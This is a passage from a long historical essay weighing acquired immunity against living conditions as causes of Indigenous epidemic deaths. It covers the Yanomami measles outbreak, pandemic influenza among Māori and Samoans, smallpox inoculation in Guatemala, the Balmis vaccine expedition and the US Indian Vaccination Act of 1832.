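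In *Turner Point by Point*, Turner and Nelson quote his account of what followed. Nearly everyone in a village fell ill at the same time. The fever left adults as helpless as children, and people lay curled in their hammocks, a position in which fluid collects at the base of the lungs. Many developed pneumonia. In the first phase of the illness, the Yanomami seemed to Neel's team about as sick as Europeans with measles. A year later, those who had recovered had antibody levels as high as those of Europeans.

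Neel and his colleagues concluded in 1970 that innate susceptibility explained little of the high death rates. They expected measles to kill few if any more Native people than Europeans who had never been exposed to it, provided that both groups had similar care and similar earlier exposure to other diseases, and that Native patients were less resigned to death. Neel also objected to the belief in inborn weakness on moral grounds, because he thought it had eased society's conscience about the deaths.

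Neel's judgement about severity was an impression, with no unexposed Europeans nearby for comparison, and the later antibody tests could include only survivors. In 2000 two anthropologists circulated a charge, which they attributed to a forthcoming book, that Neel had started the epidemic deliberately. Many scholars quickly rejected it. One of the two, Terence Turner, later argued instead that Neel had put research ahead of care. Trudy Turner and Jeffrey Nelson examined the same archive and concluded that he had done his best in very difficult conditions. Neither charge gives much reason to doubt the antibody results.

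Neel's account supports both sides. The Yanomami died because they lacked water, food and nursing, which are living conditions, but they lacked nurses because nobody had acquired immunity and so everybody was susceptible at once. If measles killed 20 percent of the sick when nobody could care for them and 5 percent when somebody could, the share of the whole population that died would be as follows.

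| | Everyone falls ill | A quarter fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| **No care** | 20% | 5% |
| **Good care** | 5% | 1.25% |

Immunity that kept three quarters of people well would prevent three quarters of the deaths, and so would good care. These can't be shares of a single total, because they add up to 150 percent. When two causes multiply each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the deaths between them. Immunity and care are even harder to separate in practice, because people who stay well can nurse the sick.

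### Cherokee quarantine

Crosby had listed behaviour, including ignorance of contagion, among the reasons epidemics killed so many Native Americans. Kelton, in *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*, rejects the idea that inept healers were to blame. During the smallpox dance and other medicine dances, a Cherokee village temporarily cut itself off from the outside world. According to the University of Kansas' *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation* (2015), this was an effective quarantine. As colonial pressure grew, the Cherokees found it harder to hold the dances and so lost this defence when they needed it most.

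Quarantine can protect people who have no immunity, but it leaves them without immunity, so a village that relied on it had to be able to close itself off each time the disease returned.

### Influenza in 1918 and later pandemics

Pandemics offer a partial test of the two accounts. If a virus is new to everyone, nobody has immunity from catching it in childhood, so any gap in death rates should come mostly from something else.

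*Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) cites a review that compared the death rates of Indigenous people and people of European descent in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Indigenous rate was 3.2 times as high in the continental United States, 4.8 times in Canada, 16.5 times in Samoa and 172 times in Australia. The paper also follows the gap between Māori and other New Zealanders through later pandemics.

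| Pandemic | Māori deaths per 100,000 | European or other deaths per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918, national | 4,230 | 580 | 7.3 |
| 1918–19, soldiers | 2,501 | 1,103 | 2.3 |
| 1957, national | 39.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2009, national | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The soldiers are the most informative group. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that Māori soldiers had worse food, housing or medical care than European soldiers, and the gap in death rates was much smaller among soldiers than at home. We would expect this if living conditions caused a large part of the gap at home. But the comparison is rough, because nearly all the soldiers were young men and the national figures for 1918 are not adjusted for age. Māori soldiers also still died at a higher rate than European soldiers. The remaining gap may reflect tuberculosis, which was much more common among Māori, or less childhood exposure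 to other respiratory infections.

The trend after 1918 is also uncertain. A second method for 1957, based on surnames, gave a ratio of only 2.4. The figures for 2009 do allow for age, and a blood survey from that year found no statistically significant difference in the share of Māori and Europeans who had caught the virus. A higher death rate at a similar infection rate suggests that poorer health or care caused the extra deaths.

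The two Samoas differed mainly in whether the virus got in. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that American Samoa began a strict quarantine on 23 November 1918 and kept everyone on arriving ships under observation for five days. Western Samoa had no such quarantine and lost 19 to 22 percent of its people. Food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic there worse. Fiji and Tahiti tried a weaker rule that let passengers without symptoms land at once, and it failed.

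American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths among its roughly 8,000 people when the virus arrived in 1920. Their immunity is unlikely to have improved, since the quarantine had kept the virus out. The virus may have become milder, as Tasmania's health officer believed when it reached his island late. The comparison with Western Samoa therefore shows that a government could save an unexposed people by closing a port in time, but not whether better food and care would have saved the Western Samoans once they were infected.

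In 2020 Native Americans died of COVID-19 at a higher rate than white Americans. American Indian magazine's *the plague apocalypse is us* describes how the outbreak revived the question of whether Native people lack resistance to disease. The virus was new to everyone, so a lack of childhood exposure to it cannot explain the higher death rate before vaccines. That rate combines the effects of crowded housing, chronic illness and distance from hospitals, which are hard to separate. Comparisons that ignore age also understate the gap, because COVID-19 killed mostly old people and the Native population is relatively young. In 2021 Native Americans had one of the highest vaccination rates of any group in the country, so later death rates reflect the vaccine as well as living conditions.

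### The reply from those who stress immunity

Historians who give immunity a large role can point to Iceland, where the population was too small for smallpox to become endemic. Jones himself reports that when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year. The case suggests that smallpox could kill a third of a population because people lacked acquired immunity, even without conquest or forced labour.

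Disease also sometimes arrived before the colonizers. Latin America Bureau's *the measles from the time of my grandfather* places smallpox in the Upper Xingu, in the Brazilian Amazon, many decades before the first slave-hunters got there in the eighteenth century. Jones concedes that some epidemics devastated groups whose societies still seemed intact, and that even the milder die-off ratios are enormous. The Peruvian highlands lost 71 percent of their people, and variation between places cannot explain why losses were so high nearly everywhere. Jones thinks these losses could reflect either a shared biological vulnerability or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval, and that "both positions are defensible".

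The 1918 pandemic also supports this side, because people who had already met other influenza viruses or common bacteria may have had some protection. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* reports that recent arrivals at American training camps fared worse than men of similar age who had been there longer. On troopships, soldiers and marines caught influenza about as often as the permanent crew but were more likely to die of it. A study of the Sámi in Norway that accounted for wealth, crowding and occupation also identified earlier immunity as a probable factor.

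Some evidence suggests an inherited difference. *Intensified Reactions to Measles Vaccine in Unexposed Populations of American Indians* (1971) reported unusually strong reactions to the vaccine, although Black later found normal immune responses. In Canada in 2009, First Nations patients had about 6.5 times the odds of entering intensive care with influenza, after researchers allowed for age, other illnesses, income and rural residence. The plausible range for that estimate is wide, from 2 to 21, and income is a poor measure of how many people share a house. An inherited difference remains possible, but the case for acquired immunity is much stronger.

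### When each account expects the disadvantage to end

If exposure closes the gap, each disease should become less deadly to a people after a few outbreaks, whatever else happens to them. The gap should reopen when a new disease arrives or an old one returns after a long absence. If living conditions determine the death toll, the gap should appear across many diseases at once, including those new to everyone, and narrow only when people are better fed, housed and cared for. It could widen again if they lose land or income.

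Each account explains a different part of the record. Exposure explains why smallpox and measles stopped killing a fifth or more of a population at a time in places where they returned often, and why isolation remained dangerous. *Deadly measles epidemic hits isolated Yanomami tribe* (Survival International, 2018) reported an outbreak, fifty years after Neel's expedition, in remote Yanomami communities with very little immunity, and named gold miners as a likely source.

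Living conditions better explain the smaller gap that remained. Between 1989 and 2008, generations after Europeans settled in New Zealand, Māori were still hospitalized for infectious diseases at twice the rate of people of European descent. The excess included tuberculosis, meningococcal disease and rheumatic fever, all of which are more common in crowded homes.

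## The view that medicine closed the gap: inoculation and vaccination in Spanish America

A third account is that the gap closed mainly because of medicine. Under the exposure account, people gained immunity only by surviving the disease. Inoculation, and later vaccination, could make a child immune to smallpox before an epidemic arrived, and at much less risk. If this is what closed the gap, colonized peoples stayed vulnerable until somebody found a technique and colonial governments brought it to the people who were dying. In Spanish America that took almost three centuries, and many Indigenous populations had begun to recover long before then.

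### Variolation and its spread to the Americas

Variolation, which contemporaries called inoculation, meant infecting a healthy person with smallpox on purpose. The inoculator placed a little liquid from a smallpox blister under the person's skin. The person usually had a mild case that healed without scars, and was then immune. In *La epidemia de viruela de 1780 en la Alcaldía Mayor de Totonicapán*, Mac Donald Kanter (2006) explains that smallpox normally enters through the airways, and that the same virus tends to cause a milder illness when it enters through a cut.

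People in parts of Asia and Africa had practised forms of inoculation for centuries. Western doctors took it up in 1721, when smallpox struck London and Boston. According to Education About Asia's *Variolation to Vaccine*, only a handful of people in the West had known of the practice before then. In Boston, the minister Cotton Mather had learned of it from Onesimus, a West African man he held in slavery, who had undergone the procedure himself.

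Inoculation reached Spanish America slowly. *The World's First Immunization Campaign* (Mark and Rigau-Pérez, 2009) lists its use around Bogotá in 1756–57, in Santiago de Chile in 1765, in Lima in 1777, in Mexico in 1779 and in Guatemala in 1780. Doctors mostly used it once an epidemic had begun. According to East Carolina University's *The Spanish Royal Maritime Vaccination Expedition to the New World 1803-1806*, Mexico City opened a clinic during the epidemic of 1779–80 and asked parents to bring their children, with little success. In 1797, with smallpox spreading again, the viceroy urged local officials to inoculate every child in the realm.

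### When inoculation was worth the risk

Mark and Rigau-Pérez cite figures from a study of Britain. Natural smallpox killed 15 to 33 percent of those who caught it, while inoculation in the late eighteenth century killed less than 0.2 percent. For someone certain to catch smallpox, inoculation therefore cut the risk of death by a factor of at least 75. But critics pointed out that a person might never catch it. If p is the chance of catching smallpox without inoculation, then inoculation is the safer choice when

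p × (death rate of natural smallpox) > death rate of inoculation

If natural smallpox kills 15 percent of those who catch it and inoculation kills 0.2 percent, inoculation lowers a person's risk of death when their chance of catching smallpox, p, exceeds 0.2/15, or about 1.3 percent. If natural smallpox kills 33 percent, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent. Where smallpox came back every ten or twenty years, nearly every child's chance of catching it was much higher than either threshold.

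This calculation leaves out the risk to neighbours. An inoculated person had real smallpox and could pass it on to others, who would get the disease at full strength. Suppose that one inoculated person in fifty infects one unprotected neighbour. A hundred inoculations would then cause two natural cases and between 0.3 and 0.7 deaths, more than the 0.2 deaths expected among the inoculated. The neighbours could also infect others. Inoculation was therefore safest for a community when everyone susceptible was inoculated at once, or when smallpox had already arrived and unprotected people were likely to be exposed anyway.

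### José Flores and the Maya highlands

José Flores, a physician born in Chiapas, introduced inoculation to the Audiencia of Guatemala, a Spanish jurisdiction that covered Central America and part of what is now southern Mexico. Few (2020) describes his campaigns in *Epidemics, indigenous communities, and public health in the COVID-19 era*. Flores began inoculating people in the capital, Nueva Guatemala, in 1780, but the authorities did not take inoculation to the Maya communities of the highlands until the 1790s.

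The capital was poorly equipped for an epidemic. Earthquakes had wrecked the previous capital in 1773, and the new one was still under construction, with expensive food and no formal hospital. The head of the Audiencia allowed inoculation on condition that nobody was forced to accept it. The city council divided the town into four sectors, whose leaders arranged inoculations and handed out food, clothing and bedding. By late August officials had counted 8,667 people sick with smallpox. Flores had inoculated about 200 people, one of whom died.

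Few credits inoculation, along with quarantine and food relief, with a dramatic improvement in survival in the capital. The August figures show more than 40 natural cases for every inoculation, so food and nursing probably accounted for most of the improvement. East Carolina University's chronology says several thousand children were inoculated in the end, but Few's earlier article, *Circulating smallpox knowledge* (2010), says the surviving sources leave the total unclear.

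The highlands fared much worse. *Destroying Generation after Generation* counts 4,215 smallpox deaths in the Cuchumatán highlands in 1780–81, about 15 percent of the population. Individual towns lost between 8 and 38 percent. Mac Donald Kanter found that children made up more than 60 percent of the dead in the wider province. He attributes the high toll to the 19 years since the previous epidemic, because after so long a gap few people had acquired immunity. That supports the exposure account. The formulas given earlier for a returning epidemic predict a 15 percent loss after a 19-year gap, though the match is partly luck because the birth and death rates in that example were assumed.

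When smallpox approached again in 1794, Flores published a manual for inoculating Maya communities. He had already borrowed one Maya technique, a poultice of blister beetles that raised a blister the inoculator could easily open to insert the smallpox matter. After reports that parents shuddered at the European lancet and thought the doctors meant to kill their children, Flores suggested using the obsidian blades with which Maya healers bled their patients. He told officials to avoid violence and treat people gently.

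Some communities incorporated inoculation into their own healing and religious practices. Francisco Chamorro, a regional official, reported that he had taught Maya healers to perform it despite their fear of the lancet. He also described a mother who took her inoculated child in her arms, presented him to the mountains and burned copal incense while asking the hills for his health. She then went back to the church to ask the town's patron saint for the same.

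Elsewhere officials ignored Flores's advice. *La epidemia de viruela de 1794-1795 en Chiapas y Guatemala* (Guillén Villafuerte 2022) describes a campaign that involved mayors, magistrates and parish priests, and Few shows that soldiers took part too. When the people of San Mateo Ixtatán resisted inoculation, Chamorro had soldiers destroy their steam baths, which the Maya used to treat illness and the authorities blamed for spreading it. In Nebaj a medical team went from house to house to bleed people by force, and families hid their sick or fled. Guards took infected children from their parents. Few writes that such methods made Maya communities more distrustful over the next decade. Some towns emptied when they heard that a medical team was coming, and others threatened or attacked its members.

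In Santa Eulalia the team inoculated about two thirds of the residents, and smallpox killed 25 percent of the rest. The governor of Ciudad Real de Chiapas reported 218 deaths among 8,915 people inoculated in heavily Maya districts. He contrasted this with 9,943 deaths in the 1780 epidemic, but the comparison proves little because he did not say how many people caught smallpox in 1780 or how many uninoculated people died this time.

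His figures do give a death rate of 2.4 percent after inoculation, at least twelve times the British rate. Hunger, poor technique, or infection before inoculation could explain the difference. In Santa Eulalia, natural smallpox killed 25 percent of those who caught it. At those rates, inoculation was safer for anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of catching the disease, and in an epidemic most unprotected people had a higher chance than that.

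### Carrying live vaccine across the Atlantic

In 1798 the English physician Edward Jenner published a safer method, which was to infect people with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle that also protected against smallpox. Two years earlier he had given cowpox to an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, and six weeks later inoculated him with smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Vaccination with cowpox could not start a smallpox epidemic, so it removed the main objection to inoculation and made it reasonable to protect one village or family at a time.

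The vaccine reached Spain in December 1800, but it was difficult to get across the ocean. Doctors dried it on threads or sealed it between glass plates, and on long voyages, especially in the heat, it lost its power to infect. *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine* quotes a Spanish doctor whose glass plates had worked throughout Spain but failed when he sent them to Havana. It was more reliable to carry the vaccine in people. A vaccinated child developed a blister, and after about a week a doctor could use its liquid to vaccinate the next child, a method known as arm-to-arm transmission.

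A smallpox epidemic in New Granada, roughly present-day Colombia, led officials there to ask for the vaccine in 1802. In March 1803 King Carlos IV told the Council of the Indies, which handled colonial affairs, to find a way to send it. The Council had already asked Flores, by then living in Madrid, for a plan. Age of Revolutions' *Divine Interventions* (2022) notes that the councillors worried most about how to persuade colonial subjects to accept vaccination, and that Flores's experience in Guatemala made him indispensable to them. He proposed two expeditions, one to the Caribbean, Mexico and Central America and one to South America. According to Mac Donald Kanter, he also recommended that priests vaccinate children a few months after baptism, so that families would see it as another religious duty.

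The government gave the command to Francisco Xavier de Balmis, a military surgeon who had translated a French book on vaccination. He planned to vaccinate the population free of charge, train local doctors, and set up vaccination boards to keep the vaccine alive, distribute it and record its use.

The expedition sailed from Corunna on 30 November 1803. It carried 22 orphaned boys aged three to nine who had never had smallpox or cowpox. Isabel Zendala y Gómez, who ran the city's foundling home, came to look after them. Andrade explains in *The Balmis expedition of 1803* that Balmis vaccinated two boys at a time. Eleven pairs at a week each would last 77 days, and the ship reached Puerto Rico after 71. The staff also vaccinated people during a four-week stop in the Canary Islands, which may have let them save some of the boys for later.

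### The routes of Balmis and Salvany

In Puerto Rico, Balmis found that a local doctor, Francisco Oller, had already obtained vaccine from the Danish island of St Thomas. Balmis questioned its quality, quarrelled with the authorities and left without setting up a complete programme. People in Caracas welcomed him with fireworks and a thanksgiving Mass. His team vaccinated more than 12,000 people in Venezuela in less than a month and founded the first central vaccination board, which became the model for the others in Spanish America.

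The expedition then divided. Balmis went on to Cuba and Mexico. In February 1805 he sailed from Acapulco to the Philippines with 26 Mexican boys, and later took vaccine to Macao and Canton before returning to Spain in 1806. His deputy, the surgeon José Salvany, set out for South America with three colleagues and four Venezuelan boys. Salvany's ship ran aground at the mouth of the Magdalena River, but everyone aboard and the vaccine survived. Over the next six years he covered about 4,000 kilometres by boat, by mule, on foot and sometimes on porters' backs. He lost an eye on the way and died in Cochabamba, in present-day Bolivia, in 1810. Two of his colleagues carried on in Chile until 1812.

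The dates in the table come from Mark and Rigau-Pérez. The counts come from them and from Tarrago's *The Balmis-Salvany Smallpox Expedition* (2001). The table uses modern place names.

| Place | First successful vaccination | Expedition arrived | Vaccinations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | November 1803, vaccine from St Thomas | February 1804 | No count |
| Venezuela | March 1804, by the expedition | March 1804 | Over 12,000 |
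| Cuba | February 1804, vaccine from Puerto Rico | May 1804 | No count |
| Mexico | April 1804, vaccine from Cuba | June 1804 | At least 100,000 |
| Guatemala | May 1804, vaccine from Veracruz | Late 1804 | No count |
| Colombia | May 1804, by the expedition | May 1804 | Over 56,000 |
| Philippines | April 1805, by the expedition | April 1805 | Over 20,000 |
| Ecuador | May 1805, by the expedition | May 1805 | Over 10,000 in two towns |
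| Peru | October 1805, vaccine from Buenos Aires | December 1805 | 22,726 or nearly 200,000 |
| Chile | October 1805, vaccine from Buenos Aires | December 1807 | No count |
| Bolivia | February 1806, vaccine from Lima | Early 1809 | No count |

Vaccine reached seven of the ten American territories before the expedition did. According to *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America*, colonial authorities and doctors requested vaccine from places that already had it rather than simply waiting for Balmis. Vaccine reached Buenos Aires from Portugal by way of Brazil, then went on to Lima and Santiago by mail and ship. Most of Spanish America would probably have had some vaccine by 1806 without the royal expedition.

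The expedition made vaccination more organized. In Lima, Salvany found doctors selling vaccine, and the city council saw no need for him. People who earned money from vaccination gave little support to offering it free until a new viceroy took Salvany's side. In Mexico, vaccination was already under way when Balmis arrived, but there was no general plan for it. Expedition staff also made many detours to small villages where most people were Indigenous. Doctors who charged fees in port cities had little reason to make such trips.

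### How many people the expedition protected

The vaccination counts for Venezuela, Colombia, Mexico, the Philippines and Peru add up to nearly 390,000 with the higher figure for Peru. That figure, nearly 200,000, is more than half the total and comes from one statement in Salvany's last report, in March 1809. Tarrago's figure of 22,726 seems to cover only the people Salvany vaccinated after the new viceroy took office in 1806, while the report may include the work of local doctors and boards. Tarrago's town counts suggest how many people Salvany's own team could vaccinate: 2,761 in five days in Trujillo, 4,000 in Lambayeque and 1,000 in Cajamarca. At that pace, the team would have needed a lot of local help to reach nearly 200,000.

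Manuel Grajales, one of Salvany's assistants, claimed to have personally vaccinated more than 400,000 people in close to a decade. That averages about 120 a day for nine years, much of which he spent travelling. His claim may include people his colleagues vaccinated, so adding it to the regional counts would probably count many people twice. All these numbers come from the vaccinators, who had reason to report success, and vaccination did not always work. Mark and Rigau-Pérez nevertheless think that hundreds of thousands gained protection, and the regional counts make that believable.

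Even the solid figures are small compared with the populations involved. East Carolina University estimates that the 100,000 people vaccinated in Mexico were about 2 percent of the population and perhaps 20 percent of those who could have benefited. If births replaced 4 percent of the population each year, as in the earlier example, the number of susceptible children born in Mexico in six months would have matched the number of people Balmis protected in eight. Bringing a country near the herd immunity threshold and keeping it there depended on the boards, because a single tour could not do it.

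### How places lost the vaccine

Arm-to-arm transmission required people who were not yet immune, and each successful vaccination left one fewer. Balmis faced this shortage at Veracruz in July 1804. Vaccination had started there in April and no volunteers came forward, so the governor supplied ten soldiers to keep the vaccine going.

The boards had the same problem permanently. A board that vaccinated two children a week needed about 100 unvaccinated children a year, which is every child born in a town of 2,600 people at a birth rate of 4 percent. A smaller place had to bring in children from elsewhere or obtain fresh vaccine when its own died out. The boards also got no special funding from the impoverished state, and the wars of independence, which began in 1810, disrupted many of them.

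Vaccine supplies began to die out early. Macao received vaccine from Manila in May 1805 but had lost it by the time Balmis arrived in September. Canton also lost its first supply. In 1810 the government sent Balmis back to Mexico to reintroduce vaccine where it had died out and to search for local cowpox, which could have supplied fresh material without passing it from child to child.

The Mexican province of Guanajuato, however, preserved its vaccine and had no smallpox epidemic for 25 years after the expedition came. San Luis Potosí continued vaccinating, though irregularly, until 1821. Britain's *Report of the National Vaccine Establishment* cites the Mexican writer Servando de Mier, who believed that the expedition had left nobody in Mexico unvaccinated and that smallpox had been absent for fourteen years. The first claim cannot be right if Balmis reached only 2 percent of the population.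 The second may be true of some provinces, as it was of Guanajuato.

### Consent and the use of children

Vaccination was officially voluntary, but in Mexico City an official forced twelve people to accept it so that the chain of vaccinations would not break. He then dragged in twenty Indigenous women, who let him vaccinate their children only after much pleading. The women went straight to the nearest apothecary for an antidote to what they took to be poison.

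Indigenous responses in the Andes varied. Tarrago describes villages that welcomed Salvany as a saviour, and in Cajamarca people danced in his honour. The town of Chocope invited him, but when its people saw how simple the operation was, they doubted that it could work, accused him of lying and called him the Antichrist. Salvany complained that Indians doubted everything, above all what white men proposed. Their distrust was understandable after nearly three centuries of tribute and forced labour, and some of their caution was justified. *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples* notes that arm-to-arm vaccination could pass on syphilis, hepatitis and tuberculosis. Balmis insisted that the vaccine had never done any harm, but his teams moved on too quickly to notice such infections.

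The children who carried the vaccine had no real say. Four of the 62 who took part in the sea voyages died. Balmis wrote that the Mexican boys crossed the Pacific lying on the floor among filth and huge rats, and that the ship's motion threw them against one another. Their parents had accepted payment and a promise that the boys would come home. In Cuba, according to Andrade, Balmis could find no children and bought three enslaved people to carry the vaccine to Mexico. Enslaved people from Brazil also carried it to the Río de la Plata. *Instruments and agents of control* criticizes traditional histories of medicine for mentioning such practices without treating them as wrong.

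Mark and Rigau-Pérez are more favourable to the organizers. They argue that the Spanish boys must have been well treated, because the chain depended on their health and sickly children would have put off other parents. Teachers and merchants in Mexico City later adopted most of the boys, which gave them better prospects than they had as foundlings. But officials chose them because they had no parents who could refuse. In Madrid, officials had also tried to test a supposed vaccine made from goat pox on foundlings, until the women who ran the home stopped them.

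### Why the Crown paid for vaccination

The Crown had financial as well as humanitarian reasons to fight smallpox, because Indigenous people paid tribute and supplied much of the empire's labour. A smallpox guide that the Guatemalan authorities approved in 1769 appealed to Christian charity, then added that losing so many tribute payers would harm the Crown. In 1803 the president of the Council of the Indies supported the vaccination expedition on similar grounds. He reasoned that because Native Americans suffered most from smallpox, saving them would bring the treasury more income.

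Mark and Rigau-Pérez believe that the king himself acted out of compassion. Spain also had a reason to protect the people it ruled for as long as it depended on their work and taxes. That interest helps explain why an almost bankrupt government paid for the expedition, but it gave officials no reason to loosen their control over the people they were saving.

### The effect on Indigenous deaths

Nobody knows how many Indigenous lives vaccination saved. Mark and Rigau-Pérez found no complete records of smallpox cases in the years after the expedition, or of how many people of each class or race received the vaccine.

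The missing breakdown matters because the disease disadvantage is a comparison between two groups, so vaccination could save many lives and still widen the gap. Suppose smallpox kills 2 in every 1,000 colonists and 4 in every 1,000 Indigenous people each year. If vaccination then protects 80 percent of the colonists but only 20 percent of the Indigenous population, the death rates fall to 0.4 and 3.2, and the Indigenous rate goes from twice the colonists' to eight times. The expedition's visits to Indigenous villages would have helped keep the gap from widening, but nobody can say by how much. In the United States and Canada too, governments decided which Indigenous peoples would receive the vaccine.

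The best local evidence comes from the Cuchumatán highlands, where the population had been recovering since about 1680, more than a century before any vaccine. Smallpox in 1780–81 reduced it to below its level of a decade earlier. By 1825 it had grown by half, from about 23,000 to about 34,700, and *Destroying Generation after Generation* attributes part of that growth to vaccination.

That is plausible, since one epidemic could wipe out ten years of growth. But smallpox returned to several towns between 1803 and 1807 despite the vaccinators' efforts. Population growth was also slower between 1811 and 1825, at about 1.1 percent a year, than in the decade before the 1780 epidemic, when the counts suggest 1.8 percent. These rates are approximate because the counts are rough and were not all made the same way.

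Vaccination also did not protect against other diseases. In the town of San Sebastián Huehuetenango, smallpox killed 252 people in 1780–81, and an epidemic that was probably typhus killed more than 1,000 between 1796 and 1799.

Smallpox had reached the Caribbean by 1518. Indigenous Americans lived with it for about 286 years before safe protection arrived, and for another 167 before vaccination ended its spread in the Americas. Brazil recorded the region's last cases in 1971, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that had begun in 1967.

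## Selective protection: the Indian Vaccination Act of 1832 and the epidemic of 1837–38

In 1832 the United States began a national programme to vaccinate Native Americans, 34 years after Jenner published his method and 28 years after Balmis reached Mexico. Its doctors vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But the secretary of war excluded the peoples of the upper Missouri River, and in 1837 smallpox killed about nine in ten of the Mandans there. By then American doctors had used the vaccine for decades, and the programme had ended its first year with money unspent. The case is therefore a better test than the Spanish campaigns of how much a remedy helps people who depend on others to provide it.

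### Smallpox on the plains and the vote in Congress

*State Preventive Medicine* (Bloch Rubin, 2020) describes a few earlier attempts by American officials. Army surgeons vaccinated Native communities near several Ohio forts in 1802 because an epidemic would have endangered the soldiers. In 1803 President Jefferson told the explorers Lewis and Clark to carry cowpox west and explain its use, but the material lost its power to infect. In 1830 the acting secretary of war allowed Indian agents, the officials who dealt with particular tribes, to hire doctors when necessary.

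Smallpox then spread across the central plains in 1831 and 1832. John Dougherty, the agent on the Missouri, and other agents begged their superiors for help, and the Baptist missionary Isaac McCoy lobbied members of Congress in person. Pearson (2003), in *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease*, connects their success with removal, the policy of forcing eastern tribes west of the Mississippi. Congress was planning to send another 72,000 people into the infected region. Settlers also supported vaccination, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1832*, because they feared catching smallpox from Native people, although the infection had more often travelled the other way.

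In the House, John Bell of Tennessee read a War Department report that people were dying so fast that the survivors had stopped burying them. Southern opponents wanted to halve the proposed $12,000, cut the doctors' pay from $6 a day to $4, and deny the secretary of war any discretion over the money. In the Senate, Buckner of Missouri called Native Americans "our natural enemy" and warned that the bill would set an expensive precedent. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 10, and it became law on 5 May 1832.

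Nine of the ten senators who voted against the Act came from states that favoured removal, which counts against the view that it was simply a tool of removal. But Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, supported both policies, and Bloch Rubin argues that the programme combined concern for Native people's welfare with an interest in moving them efficiently.

The Act offered vaccination to tribes on the "frontier" but did not define the word or name any tribe to be excluded. Cass therefore decided who received the vaccine. No Native people helped design the programme.

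### How many people received the vaccine

Federal officials had counted 17,045 vaccinations by 1 February 1833. The first official account of the programme is Cass's *Vaccination—Indians* (1833), which Elbert Herring, the commissioner of Indian affairs, wrote and Cass sent to Congress. The table's figures come from that document, except for the eastern Creek number, which comes from Pearson.

| People | Vaccinations |
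|---|---|
| Eastern Creeks | 6,839 |
| Sioux and others on the Missouri | 3,000 |
| Osages | 2,177 |
| Chippewas and Ottawas | 2,070 |
| Shawnees, Kickapoos and others | 1,695 |
| Sioux near Fort Snelling | 665 |
| Potawatomies and Miamis | 599 |
| **Total** | **17,045** |

The sum matches the official total exactly, so the total includes the Creek vaccinations, which doctors carried out before the Act passed and Congress paid for afterwards. These made up about 40 percent of the programme's first-year count. Cass had also set aside money for the Choctaws, the western Cherokees and the Seminoles, but the document records no vaccinations among them.

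Pearson estimates that between 38,745 and 54,416 people had been vaccinated by about 1841, after Congress added $5,000 in 1839. The lower figure consists of 21,036 reported vaccinations, 9,471 that doctors reported late, and 8,238 people counted in a census south of Lake Superior, where agents were concentrating their efforts. Nobody recorded that everyone in the census count was vaccinated, and without that group the minimum is about 30,500.

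Pearson estimates the upper figure by dividing $14,692.50 of spending by an average cost of 27 cents per person. She also says that a lower spending total, $13,192.50, would have paid for 38,745 vaccinations at the same price, but the division gives about 48,900. The method also assumes that all the money bought vaccinations, but Henry Schoolcraft, an agent in the north, spent his share on an expedition whose main work was mapping Chippewa country and looking for metals, with vaccination secondary. Still, many doctors kept poor records, so the true number could be well above 30,500. *An Empire of Remedy* puts it at roughly 50,000.

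The vaccinations were numerous but still left many people exposed. Bloch Rubin calculates that they equalled only about a quarter of the population that the government eventually removed to reservations. That is far below the level needed for herd immunity to smallpox, which is about 80 percent.

### Cass's order of 9 May 1832

Four days after the Act passed, Cass sent Dougherty his instructions for the Missouri. He wrote that no surgeon was under any circumstances to go farther upriver than the Mandan villages, "and I think not higher than the Arikaras". The Arikaras lived downriver from the Mandans, and the Hidatsas were the Mandans' northern neighbours.

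Pearson reads the order as excluding all three peoples, along with the Assiniboines, Crees and Blackfeet beyond them, but its wording is slightly less absolute. It excludes everyone upriver of the Mandans, discourages a visit to the Mandans themselves, and would have allowed a surgeon to stop at the Arikara villages. No federal doctor reached any of these peoples.

Herring removed the ambiguity on 5 January 1833, when he turned down both a doctor's offer to make a second expedition and Dougherty's request for one. The doctor, Meredith Martin, was one of two whom Dougherty had already sent out. According to Varvel's *Dr. Martin Vaccinates the Lakota*, Martin vaccinated about 2,500 people, including Iowas, Omahas and several groups of Sioux. He had to return in October and missed many others for lack of time. Varvel's *Dr. Martin's Letter* quotes his offer to go back in March 1833 on a steamboat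 bound for the mouth of the Yellowstone, far above the Mandan villages, and vaccinate people on his way down.

Twenty-six days later, Herring told Congress that the programme had not yet reached some tribes and that the remaining money would cover everything important in the coming season. He expected some to be left over and suggested spending it on the health of people the government was removing.

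### Why Cass left out the upper Missouri

Historians have proposed several reasons for the exclusion. Michael Trimble blamed delay. Dougherty's doctors did not reach Fort Leavenworth, in present-day Kansas, until mid-July, Dougherty joined them only in August, and one doctor ran out of vaccine. These delays can explain why Martin missed people inside his district, but not Cass's order, written two months earlier, or Herring's refusal of an expedition that would have started in good time. Pearson makes much the same objection.

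There was also enough money to vaccinate the Mandans. Cass's report shows that $3,807.50 of the $12,000 was still uncommitted. About 3,000 vaccinations in Dougherty's district had cost $1,824.50, or 61 cents each. At that price, the balance would have paid for about 6,200 more, and there were only about 2,000 Mandans. Vaccinations farther upriver would have cost more per person, but hardly three times as much, since a doctor could travel by steamboat.

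David Ferch, who also thought the money was sufficient, argued that Cass no longer considered the upper Missouri fur trade worth protecting because costs and violence had risen. Joshua Pilcher, a former trader who became agent to the Sioux, recalled in 1838 that the trade had come to a standstill by 1831, which supports Ferch's argument. But a steamboat was due to go up the river in 1833, so someone still expected the trade to be profitable. Ferch could be right about what Cass believed even if the trade was healthier than Cass thought.

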